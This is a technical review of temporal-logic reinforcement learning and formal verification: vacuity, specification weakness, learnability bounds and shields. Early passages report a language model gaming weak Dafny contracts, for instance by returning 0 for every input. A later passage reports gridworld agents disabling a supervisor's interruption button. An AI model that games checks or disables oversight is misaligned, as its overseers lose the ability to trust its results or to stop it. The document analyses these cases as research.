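In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny code. The tasks were programming exercises with formal contracts, 618 for training and 265 for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 if it changed the contract or switched off the verifier. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at that point.

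Tan then examined the model's answers to five validation tasks at successive stages of training. They had become short and repetitive, and two examples show why:

- In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0 for every input.
- In a task about the remaining area of a farm, the contract included a helper function with the complete formula. The model's program simply called this function.

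Tan calls both "specification hacking", but the first is more serious because the program doesn't solve the task. The second program returns the correct answer as the contract defines it, but skips the intended programming work. The verifier made no mistake in either case. With only five tasks examined, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

Tan addressed this by filtering the tasks. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how faithfully each contract expressed the intended task, how much of the solution it revealed and how difficult the task was. Filtering reduced a wider collection of 2,334 tasks to 1,149, including some whose contracts revealed a little of the solution.

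When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Tan interprets the lower reward as a more faithful measure of skill. That is plausible, but harder tasks would also lower the reward, so the lower reward doesn't show how many shortcuts remained. Comparing the programs' outputs with trusted solutions would test this more directly.

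A second experiment on the filtered tasks used a model with 30 billion parameters, which had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. By the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. In the abstract, Tan describes this as an increase in the verified pass rate from 9.7%, but that figure is the earlier run's average reward of 0.097. A model could score slightly more than that with programs that always compiled but never verified. Tan acknowledges that the model size, the number of attempts and the reward scheme also changed between the two runs. A fairer baseline is the larger model before training, which solved 5.4% with the same four attempts. The error messages seem to have contributed little to the solutions themselves, since 87 of the 90 successful validation runs in the logs succeeded on the first attempt.

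Tan also acknowledges that checks for cheating can't fully detect a weak contract, because a program that exploits one breaks no rule. The problem also occurs outside training exercises. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier study that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

*DafnyCert* proposes certificates that let anyone check whether a contract is weak. The evidence of weakness is that two implementations meet the contract but return different outputs for the same input. In the cowbell task, for example, one program could return 0 and another 1. Such a difference is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error, since some tasks have several correct answers. A designer can test a temporal formula similarly, by looking for a run that satisfies it but is still unacceptable.

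Contracts written by a language model can also be too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a model trained with reinforcement learning to write Dafny specifications. In 60 of them the specification was too weak, and the code often verified anyway. Only four were trivial specifications of the kind a model might write to cheat, so most of the weak ones looked like genuine attempts.

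## Whether a satisfied formula explains what was learned

Even when a formula is correct and a policy satisfies it, one of its clauses may never have come into play. Bacchiani's 2026 audit of agents trained with temporal logic illustrates this with a version of Frozen Lake in which the agent doesn't slip. The formula is

F goal and G not hole and G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires an agent that steps on the square labelled *act* to visit the square labelled *reset* afterwards. Stepping on *act* is optional. One route to the goal crosses *act* and then *reset*, and another avoids *act*. Both routes avoid the holes, earn the same task reward and satisfy the formula every time, but only the first gives evidence that the agent resets after acting. If the map were later changed so that every route crossed *act*, an agent that had learned the second route might go to the goal without visiting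 *reset*.

Hardware engineers call this kind of empty success vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues first described formulas that pass because a trigger never occurs, and that Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to any part of a formula that doesn't affect the result. In Beer and colleagues' experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and each case pointed to a real problem. Commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* notes that nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that check the work of AI agents.

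### Measuring vacuity in a policy

One can test whether part of a formula mattered in a successful run by replacing that part with something stricter and checking whether the run still passes. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G(act → F false), which means "never step on *act*". The route through *act* now fails, so the requirement to reset mattered on that route, but it did not matter on the route that avoids *act*, which still passes.

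*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a similar test for single recordings. In one example, every request made in the first five time units must be acknowledged within ten units of being made. A recording with no requests in the first five units satisfies this requirement vacuously.

Bacchiani turns the test into a statistic for a whole policy called conditional vacuity, which is the share of successful runs that did not exercise the clause. If a policy has ten successful runs and four of them exercised the clause, its conditional vacuity is 0.6. Failed runs don't count. If they did, ten further failures would lower the figure to 0.3, and the policy would look less vacuous only because it failed more often.

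An earlier experiment shows how much this can change the picture. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, label a rule at each step of a run as active, satisfied, inactive or violated. They tracked the rule G(key → F open door) in a small treasure-hunting game. After 20 training iterations, 25 test runs produced these results:

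| What happened | Runs | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the key but didn't open the door afterwards | 20 | no |
| The agent never reached the key | 4 | yes, vacuously |
| The agent took the key and opened the door | 1 | yes |

The rule held in 5 of 25 runs (20%), but in four of those five it held vacuously, a conditional vacuity of 0.8. Only the remaining run showed the behaviour the rule was about. By iteration 40, the agent completed the sequence in 11 of 25 runs.

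The environment, rather than the agent, may cause high vacuity. If the only *act* square lies behind a wall, no policy can exercise the clause. Bacchiani therefore calculates an environmental floor, the lowest conditional vacuity of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability η. A policy with a vacuity of 0.6 is 0.6 above the floor if the floor is zero, but if the floor is also 0.6, the policy exercises the clause as often as the environment allows.

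A developer can find the floor by binary search over a value v. At each step, a linear program checks whether some policy succeeds with probability at least η while its probability of succeeding vacuously is at most v times its probability of success. This works because both conditions are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each product state, but it requires a small environment with known transition probabilities. In a larger environment, a developer can still estimate vacuity from sampled runs, though ten runs don't give much precision. If six of the ten are vacuous, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 26% to 88%. The floor is harder to estimate because it depends on policies that nobody has trained.

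### How the reward affected vacuity in Frozen Lake

A floor of zero means that a non-vacuous policy exists, but an agent may fail to find one for reasons unrelated to the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, Bacchiani compares each policy with others that perform similarly well. Two policies match if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their task returns by at most 5% of the range of returns. A policy's excess vacuity is its vacuity minus the average vacuity of the other policies that match it.

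In Frozen Lake, 50 Q-learning agents were trained on each of three rewards. The first was the ordinary task reward, the second was given at the end of a run if the agent had satisfied the formula, and the third added potential-based shaping to the second.

| Reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval | Policies that avoided *act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
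| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Acceptance with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The task-only row has 49 policies because one didn't satisfy the formula, which leaves its conditional vacuity undefined. The counts in the last column are inferred from the averages. The environment and the trained policies are deterministic, so each policy always takes the same route and has a vacuity of 0 or 1. Given that 44 of the acceptance-only policies had positive excess, these counts reproduce all three averages.

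The counts matter because excess vacuity measures each policy relative to the others. The excesses add up to zero, so a high figure for one reward lowers the others. About half of the shaped agents avoided *act*, roughly what chance would produce, so shaping's negative figure doesn't show that it taught agents to seek out the clause. By contrast, 88% of agents rewarded only for acceptance avoided *act*.

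All these routes were optimal, so the reward only affected which one an agent settled on. Agents may have learned to avoid *act* because an agent that steps on it and doesn't reset gets no acceptance reward. Early in training, when agents often move at random, avoiding *act* would then earn that reward more often.

Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, with other learning and exploration rates, and with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the policy it is following. These checks make a coding error or a lucky set of seeds a less likely explanation for the result. The audit shows that the effect can occur, but it doesn't establish how common it is. Frozen Lake is the only environment in which he found that the reward changed vacuity among matched policies, and he added the optional *act* square to the standard game for this purpose.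 The audit is also a single-author preprint, and all its environments are small enough to store the learned values in a table.

### When the environment or the task decides

In other environments, all three rewards led to the same result. In a taxi game, the agent had to return to a maintenance location after any maintenance warning. Every trained agent delivered its passenger without triggering a warning, so this requirement was always satisfied vacuously. In an office grid, agents had to avoid decorations, but a route around them was no worse than one through them, and agents took it whether or not decorations were part of their reward.

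The water tank from the first shielding experiments gave the opposite result. Its formula requires each valve setting to last at least three seconds. Agents trained on this formula almost always satisfied it, and their successful runs always exercised the two switching clauses, because a tank whose valve never moves eventually overflows or runs dry.

Bacchiani concludes that the environment fixed the clause's role in all three cases, so it should not be credited to the training method. This is convincing for the tank. For the taxi, his evidence is that 15 policies, five for each reward, agreed. His criteria accept such agreement as an alternative to a calculated floor, but the policies may have agreed only because the agents had no reason to trigger a warning, even if they could have triggered one and still succeeded.

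Vacuity can also vary for reasons other than the reward. In another office task, agents could collect coffee and mail in either order, and the formula listed both orders as alternatives. All 300 policies satisfied the formula with the same return, and each order went unused in about half of them. The intervals for excess vacuity included zero for every reward.

A matched comparison of how vacuously agents satisfy a formula makes no sense if the task reward and the formula favour different policies. This happened in Safe Interruptibility, one of the AI Safety Gridworlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. The agent has to reach a goal, but a supervisor may interrupt it on the way, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Bacchiani's formula was "F goal and G not button". Of 50 agents trained on the task reward, 47 pressed the button and so never satisfied the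 formula. All the agents trained on the formula left the button alone and satisfied the formula half the time, the maximum possible because interruptions are random. The two groups had learned different tasks. In three other grids, agents trained on some of the rewards never learned to satisfy the formula reliably, so the comparison there is about whether a reward makes the formula learnable, not how vacuously agents satisfy it.

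### When vacuity is a fault

Bacchiani advises developers to prefer the matched policy that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards it, and to add tests that force the trigger to occur. The tests are sensible in any case, but the preference is more doubtful because avoiding a trigger is sometimes the best way to comply. For example, a robot that must clean up its spills should still avoid spilling things.

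*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) contains a case like this. A delivery drone may fly over a playground only if it also visits a checkpoint, where its cargo is inspected. The drone can satisfy this rule by visiting the checkpoint, for an expected utility below 40, or by avoiding the playground, for just under 120. The method calculates both policies and chooses the second, which satisfies the rule vacuously. Nobody would want the drone to give up two-thirds of its utility just to make the checkpoint requirement relevant. Hardware engineers also don't regard every vacuity their tools detect as a problem, according to Ben-David, Copty and colleagues in *Vacuity in practice*, and they may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

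Vacuous satisfaction does become a fault when it earns the agent a reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, studied a method that gives an agent a bonus at every step where the run so far satisfies a formula. Their agent is a merchant who collects resources and sells them at a market, and the formula G(at tree → not extract) forbids cutting wood. The formula holds as long as the merchant stays away from trees, so it can collect the bonus by doing nothing.

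In their example, the merchant is in an area with bandits. If it fights its way out and completes the task without cutting wood, it collects ten bonuses plus its earnings. If it stays and keeps making hopeless attempts to escape, it collects 15 bonuses before a final penalty of 50 points. With γ = 0.9, staying is the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 60 points.

Neufeld and colleagues also calculate that the bonus must exceed 103 points to stop the merchant from cutting wood, so no bonus would work. But they subtract only one bonus for the violation. A violation of a G formula is permanent, so under their own reward definition the merchant would also lose the remaining bonuses, six in all. Any bonus above 22 points would then stop the merchant from cutting wood, and values between 22 and 60 would produce the intended behaviour. The incentive to stall is still real, since their agents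 did prolong runs and get stuck in cycles. They remedy this by penalising violations and not rewarding compliance, so that stalling brings no reward. Rewarding acceptance only once, at the end of a run, also removes the incentive to collect more bonuses.

*SpecRL* guards against a similar problem in models that write program specifications. The specification "ensures true" holds for every program, so it can receive a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that fails verification. SpecRL therefore gives trivial specifications like this one a reward of zero.

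### Why removing a clause may reveal nothing

Bacchiani proves that removing or weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, that policy is optimal for both formulas.

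The policy satisfies the stronger formula in every run, so it always satisfies the weaker one too. Its expected return is therefore 1 under either formula, which is the maximum possible.

The result also covers the shaping used in the audit. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those at the start and the end. If the final potential is a for accepted runs and a lower value b for rejected ones, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability P has an expected return of

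P + aP + b(1 − P) − Φ(start) = (1 + a − b)P + constant.

Since a is greater than b, this return rises with P, so the policies that maximise it are the same ones that maximise acceptance.

In Frozen Lake, removing the reset clause leaves "F goal and G not hole". The route through *act* and *reset* and the route that avoids *act* are both optimal with or without the clause. If agents trained with the clause and agents trained without it took different routes, the difference might only reflect how each group chose between equally good options. If both groups took the same route, that wouldn't prove the clause had no influence.

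The theorem allows one informative outcome, in which agents trained without the clause step on *act* and never reset. Their policy wouldn't be optimal under the full formula, so the clause would have ruled out something they actually did. The theorem also applies only when some policy succeeds with certainty. Safe Interruptibility has no such policy, although two formulas may share optimal policies even without one.

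Some changes to a formula fail before any training. Replacing "goal" in F goal with "true" produces a formula that every run satisfies. Two different changes can also produce the same formula. In G(act → F reset), replacing the trigger with "false" or the response with "true" removes the whole clause, so retraining can't show which part mattered. Finally, the new formula can differ from the original but agree with it on every run the environment allows.

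Bacchiani checked for such problems in 173 published task specifications, 149 from DeepLTL, a method for training agents to follow LTL instructions, and 24 from work on reward machines. There were 4,526 places where he could weaken a formula, but weakening it at 3,482 of them gave the same formula as weakening it somewhere else. Another check flagged 1,297 places as parts the whole formula can't do without, and some places fell into both groups. This screening left 631 places, or 14%, and none in the DeepLTL files passed every check. In the audit's own environments, the standard way of weakening a formula produced no valid test.

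These figures count places rather than specifications, so long formulas weigh more heavily. They imply only that weakening the specifications automatically is a poor experiment, not that the specifications are faulty. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found a more direct problem in benchmark specifications for controllers, many of which contained vacuous elements. Removing those elements could make synthesising a controller much faster.

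To show that influence can be measured, Bacchiani trained two groups of Frozen Lake agents with the same task return but different formulas. One formula required a visit to *act* and the other forbade it. The theorem doesn't apply to this pair because no policy can be perfect for both. All 50 agents in each group learned to satisfy their group's formula. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions, was 0.618 for the states the groups visited. Differences between random seeds alone would rarely produce a value above 0.026.

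That outcome was almost certain once both groups had succeeded, because one formula required what the other prohibited. The experiment confirms that the measurement can detect a large effect. It doesn't establish whether the reset clause influenced the original agents, since requiring a visit to *act* is a different intervention from requiring a reset after a visit.

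## Whether logic reduces the experience needed

Comparing trained policies doesn't show how much experience the agents needed. Many of the methods so far were meant to save experience as well as prevent accidents, since a formula splits a task into stages and a shield removes actions that end in failure. However, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most LTL formulas, no amount of experience fixed in advance guarantees a good policy in an unknown environment.

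### Why most LTL tasks have no learning guarantee

Under a PAC guarantee for an LTL task, the designer would choose a tolerated error ε and a tolerated failure probability δ, and the algorithm would return a policy after N samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's chance of satisfying the formula would have to be within ε of the best possible. N could depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

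Yang and colleagues show that such a guarantee exists only for "finitary" formulas. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "p holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach the goal" (F goal) and "never fall into the hole" (G not hole) are not finitary, because a run that has reached neither the goal nor the hole after a million steps may still reach either.

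Their central example amounts to a room with two unmarked levers. One lever opens a door to the goal and the other opens a trapdoor into a pit. Each works with probability p per pull and otherwise does nothing. The task is F goal. A robot that keeps pulling the door lever eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that keeps pulling the trapdoor lever never reaches it.

A single opening, of either the door or the trapdoor, tells the robot which lever is which. Until then, the levers look identical. If p is one in a million, the probability of seeing an opening in 10,000 trial pulls is

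1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

In the other 99% of cases, the algorithm has to guess.

To turn this into a proof, imagine a second room with the levers swapped. Any policy's success probabilities in the two rooms add up to 1. Something opens eventually in both rooms, and a pull that opens the door in one would have opened the trapdoor in the other. If ε is below one half, a policy can therefore be good enough in only one of the rooms. Data without an opening fit both rooms equally well, so in at least one of them the algorithm returns a good policy at most half the time when it has seen no opening. The probability of seeing none is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping the overall failure probability at or below δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

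N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For a tolerated failure probability of 10%, this gives:

| Probability that a lever works | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million |

For any N the designer chooses, some room has levers so unreliable that N is not enough. The same argument applies to "never fall into the pit", because the right lever also satisfies that formula and the wrong one eventually violates it. Yang and colleagues extend the result to every other non-finitary formula by labelling a similar pair of environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. The result holds even if the algorithm can test any action in any state, as the robust shields did in their simulators.

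With a deadline, one sample size can work for every value of p. Suppose the robot has to reach the goal within 100 pulls and the designer tolerates an error of 5 percentage points. If p is one in a million, even the right lever succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by only about that much. The choice matters only if p is above roughly 0.0005, and in that case about 4,500 trial pulls have at least a 90% chance of producing an opening. Without the deadline, even the rarest transition eventually happens, so the choice of lever determines the whole outcome however small p is.

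For finitary formulas in general, the proof turns the task into a reward problem with a fixed horizon, for which PAC algorithms already existed. Many experiments in this field use tasks of this kind. If every episode stops after a known number of steps, any LTLf formula is decided by then. However, the bound then grows with the episode length, and a policy that does well for 1,000 steps has no guarantee beyond them.

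Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms for LTL tasks. In the two-lever environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For one algorithm they plot in detail, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 at every value of p, but it took more samples as p fell. The other algorithms behaved similarly. A developer who doesn't know p can't tell which of these curves applies, and so can't be sure that a fixed number of samples will be enough.

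None of this contradicts the proofs that Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy for an LTL task, because those proofs don't bound how long this takes. Maximising average reward over an infinite run has a similar problem, so the difficulty isn't unique to temporal logic.

### Assumptions and objectives that restore a bound

A designer who knows more about the environment can recover a guarantee. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 1%, then 230 trial pulls reveal an opening with probability 90%. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that uses such a minimum. Some of the robust shields made the same assumption. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu, also from 2014, instead assumes a known limit on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Someone has to supply these numbers, and the guarantee no longer holds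 if the true minimum is one in a million rather than 1%.

An algorithm can also stop at a time limit and report how far its policy may be from optimal. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger did this in 2019 for formulas that require something to happen eventually. The reported error can be as large as 1, in which case the policy might be the worst possible.

A third option is to change what the agent optimises. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a simple condition under which this works. An objective assigns each infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. F goal is not uniformly continuous because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1.

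A reward machine with a constant discount factor passes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the return. The agent can treat the task as if it ended there. Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if only samples count, and that every computable objective is PAC-learnable if computation counts as well. They apply this to three objectives:

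- reward machines;
- a scheme that rewards visits to an automaton's accepting states and uses discount factors that depend on the run's history;
- geometric LTL, which gives every temporal operator a random deadline.

The guarantee then applies to the new objective, which may favour a different policy from the original formula. In the earlier two-route example, discounting made a route that fails half the time look better than one that always works. A PAC algorithm for that discounted reward would reliably learn the risky route.

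In the scheme with discount factors of 1 − r at accepting visits and 1 − r² elsewhere, a smaller r brings the objective closer to the formula but makes it depend on more of the future. With r = 0.1, whatever happens after 459 steps adds at most 0.01 to the return, whose maximum is 1. With r = 0.01, that horizon grows to about 46,000 steps. For some schemes of this type, researchers have shown that a close enough setting gives the formula's optimal policy, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

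Eventual discounting, which doesn't discount the steps between accepting visits, fails the continuity test. After a thousand steps without an accepting visit, the return can still be anything from zero to its maximum. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, so failing the test doesn't prove that the objective is unlearnable. But if every step from reaching the goal onward counts as an accepting visit in the lever room, eventual discounting ranks policies exactly as F goal does, and the impossibility proof applies to it too.

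The 2023 guarantee is also weaker in one respect than the one defined in 2021, because it requires the number of samples to be bounded, but not by a polynomial. The bound may therefore be far too large to be useful, and experiments are needed to find out how fast learning is in practice.

### What an experiment counts

The theorems measure experience in sampled transitions, while experiments may report episodes, environment steps, computing time or violations. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

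Episodes and steps disagree whenever an accident ends the episode. Suppose an agent walks along a ledge and one of the four actions at each step is a fatal one. An agent that chooses at random survives ten moves with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. A shield that blocks the fatal action raises this to 100%. To get one run of ten moves, the unshielded agent needs 17.8 episodes on average. Most of these are short, with an average length of 3.8 moves, so it needs about 67 moves in total:

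| | With the shield | Without the shield | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per completed run of ten moves | 1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Moves per completed run of ten moves | 10 | 67 | 6.7 |

The shield saves experience by either count, but the saving looks more than twice as large when counted in episodes. If a fall only reduced the reward and the agent could keep walking, the shield wouldn't save any moves in this example.

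Computing time can increase even when the agent needs less experience. Counterfactual experience extracts several updates from each move, so the agent may need fewer moves but does more computation on each. Dynamic shielding repeatedly infers a new automaton and solves a new safety game during training, and episode counts don't include the time this takes. The extra computation hardly matters if the experience comes from a slow physical robot, but in a fast simulator it may take more time than it saves.

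Violations should be counted separately from steps because a step that ends in a crash does more harm than an ordinary one. If two agents each need 50,000 steps to learn a task, their sample efficiency is the same even if one never crashes and the other crashes a thousand times.

Prior knowledge is the hardest part of the experience to account for. A shield built from a model starts with information that an ordinary learner has to collect, and building the model may also have required experience. The largest data sets for the robust shields took millions of simulated moves, which an experiment omits if it starts counting at the first training episode.

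### Faster learning with a shield

Learning was faster in some of the first shielding experiments. Jansen and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2020, when they tested the δ-shield in Pac-Man and in a warehouse where a service robot had to avoid other vehicles. They reported that agents with the shield learned better policies, committed fewer violations and needed "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" than agents without it.

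However, their agents didn't start from the same knowledge. Before building the shield, Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts or vehicles behave by watching them in other, smaller environments. To save data, they assumed that an opponent's choice depends only on roughly where the agent is, such as "near and to the north". If a ghost at a certain junction turned left in 60 of the 80 cases where Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model assigns that turn a probability of 75% in that situation.

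Jansen and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to estimate how much data this takes. To determine one such probability to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the inequality requires 738 observations. The model needs a separate estimate for each junction and each relative position of the agent, although one set of estimates can serve many environments of the same kind. The number of episodes the shielded agent needed doesn't include these observations, even though they are also experience.

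Counting episodes rather than steps also favours the shield in Pac-Man. Being caught ends the game, so shielded games last longer and, as on the ledge, give the agent more steps to learn from. A reduction by orders of magnitude in episodes may still be a large reduction in steps, but the two figures aren't interchangeable.

If an agent's model covered the rewards as well as the dangers, a planner could compute the best safe policy without any training. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this but explain that it isn't practical, because rewards in their tasks depend on which items the agent has already collected or which machines it has inspected. The safety model leaves all this out, which in their experiments made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. A shield therefore makes the most sense where the dangers are simple enough to model but the whole task is too complex.

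A fairer test would let the unshielded agent use the same safety model in another way. The agent could practise avoiding ghosts inside the model before its first real game, or use the computed risks as potentials for reward shaping. A comparison with an agent that starts without the model measures the combined effect of the shield and the model. This can help a developer who already has a model decide whether to use it, but it can't show that blocking actions is the most efficient use of it.

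A shield doesn't guarantee faster learning, either. Jansen and colleagues warn that it may restrict exploration and lead to worse policies. Much depends on the shield's model. In Goodall and Belardinelli's Pacman test, agents almost never got the food when the shield used learned probabilities, but nearly always did when it used the true ones.

### Exploration that follows the automaton

A formula can also speed up learning without blocking any actions. ε-greedy exploration chooses uniformly among all actions, including those that lead away from the next stage of the task. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) replaces some of these random choices with actions that should advance the automaton.

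Their agent still takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time. When it explores, it chooses either a random action or a "biased" one, which it finds as follows:

1. Before training, the program removes automaton transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once. It then counts how many transitions separate each automaton state from the nearest accepting one.
2. During training, it identifies the cells that would move the automaton one transition closer to acceptance.
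3. It builds a map from the moves recorded so far and finds the shortest routes to those cells. It treats cells that would trigger any unwanted automaton transition as obstacles.
4. Among equally short routes, it picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success. The biased action is the one most likely to take the robot to the next cell on that route.

In one example, a robot in a corridor has to reach either of two exits, each three steps away. The steps towards the first exit succeed with probabilities of 0.51, 0.9 and 1, so the whole route succeeds with probability 0.459. The steps towards the second exit succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which gives 0.324. The biased action leads towards the first exit, even though the first step in that direction fails 49% of the time.

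The rule can favour a poor route because it ranks routes by length first. If one exit is two steps away with a 49% chance of getting there directly, and the other is four completely reliable steps away, the biased action leads towards the nearer exit. The bias only affects which experience the agent collects, so it doesn't directly change the reward or the policy the agent is trying to learn. If the bias fades and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning still converges to the same optimal policy.

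Errors in the map therefore do less harm than errors in a shield's model. In the two smaller grids of the first experiment, Kantaros and Wang stopped updating the map after 30 or 100 episodes, and performance hardly changed.

They tested the method in grids with 100, 400 and 2,500 cells, where each move succeeded with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The four tasks had automata with 7 to 64 states, so the largest product of grid and automaton had 160,000 states. They compared the method with ε-greedy exploration, Boltzmann exploration (which chooses actions with higher estimates more often) and UCB1 (which favours actions the agent has tried less). All learners used the same automaton and reward. They tested three versions of the bias, which differed in strength and in how they faded.

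The table gives results for the largest grid after roughly equal computing time. Each number is the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula, averaged over all starting cells and five training runs:

| Task | Product states | Strong bias | Medium bias | Mild bias | Other exploration methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit several places, with a restriction on the order | 17,500 | failed | 0.58 | 0.71 | close to 0 |
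| Visit five places | 82,500 | failed | 0.55 | 0.64 | below 0.05 |
| Patrol several places forever | 40,000 | poor | 0.51 | 0.45 | below 0.2 |
| Complete either of two tasks | 160,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 for Boltzmann |

These gains are large, and they hold at equal computing time, so they already account for the extra calculations. In the last task, Boltzmann exploration reached 0.76 when it ran for almost twice as long, so the advantage there was mostly speed. In the other tasks, the alternatives learned little in 100,000 episodes.

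The advantage was much smaller in small environments. On the patrol task in the 100-cell grid, biased agents reached between 0.75 and 0.9 after 2,500 episodes, while the others reached about 0.4 but caught up with more training. In the 400-cell version of the first task, ε-greedy exploration ranked just behind the mild bias and ahead of the medium and strong ones.

The best bias strength also varied. The strong version did best on the last task in the largest grid and failed or did poorly on the other three. Kantaros and Wang suspect that it kept the agent too close to one promising route, so the agent never learned what to do elsewhere. The mild version failed on the last task in the 400-cell grid, possibly because the bias faded too soon. The paper gives conditions under which a bias makes the agent more likely to reach the next automaton stage in the shortest possible time. But these conditions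 depend on the true transition probabilities, and reaching the next stage quickly doesn't always make eventual success more likely, because the shortest path through the automaton may be the hardest one to follow in the environment.

For comparison, a conventional planner given the true transition probabilities solved the first task in half a minute in the 100-cell grid and six minutes in the 400-cell grid, with success probabilities of 0.916 and 0.911. Learning the transition probabilities to within 0.05 would have added 1.1 minutes in the 100-cell grid and 90 minutes in the 400-cell grid. In the 2,500-cell grid, the planner ran out of memory on every task. Biased exploration is most useful in grids this large, where the product is too large to store and random exploration takes too long.

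The comparison does not show how much of the gain other uses of the formula would have achieved, because none of the other learners used reward shaping or counterfactual experience, two techniques that draw on the same automaton. Kantaros and Wang say their method can be combined with additional rewards for progress, so the techniques may complement each other. They measure success and computing time rather than collisions during training. An agent that heads for the goal sooner may have fewer accidents, or it may reach the dangerous places earlier.

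### Tasks that agents learned only with shaping

The clearest evidence on reward comes from the parts of Bacchiani's audit where some agents never satisfied the formula, so vacuity could not be measured for them. All his agents learned over the same product states with the same algorithm, and only the reward differed. No agent had extra information about its current state, so the audit avoids one weakness of the shielding comparisons.

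Two of the tasks are the grids with coloured regions from the first shielding experiments. Bacchiani trained agents there on the same three rewards as in Frozen Lake:

| Grid | Task reward | Acceptance only | Acceptance with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Each cell shows how many random seeds led to a policy that satisfied the formula. The shaped agents needed at most 3,000 episodes. For the others, training runs of up to 1 million episodes on the task reward and 2 million on the acceptance reward, done as a check, didn't change the result.

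The comparison between the two right-hand columns is more informative because the agents had the same best policies to find with or without shaping. The agents with shaping found them hundreds of times faster than the others could have. The task reward may have a different best policy, so the agents trained on it may have failed to satisfy the formula for reasons other than slow learning.

The acceptance reward is probably too rare to learn from here. If random exploration completed the task without a violation once in 10 million episodes, the chance of a first reward within 2 million episodes would be about 18%. Until then, the agent can't distinguish a run that hit a wall immediately from one that visited every colour but the last. This resembles the room with two levers, except that the rare event here is a long sequence of ordinary moves, which a better reward can break into smaller steps.

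It's less clear which part of the shaping helped. The formula has a single proposition for having visited all the colours, so moving from one colour to the next doesn't change what remains of the formula, but hitting a wall makes it false. If the potential depends only on the state of the formula, the shaped agents may have benefited mainly from an immediate penalty for mistakes, which let them learn to survive before they first finished the task. Training agents with an acceptance reward and a simple penalty for violations would test this explanation.

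The agents also explored rather little, taking a random action 30% of the time at first and 2% by the end. Neither unshaped group used a method such as biased exploration, which might have found a satisfying run without changing the reward. Shaping was enough to make these tasks learnable, but the results don't show whether it was necessary.

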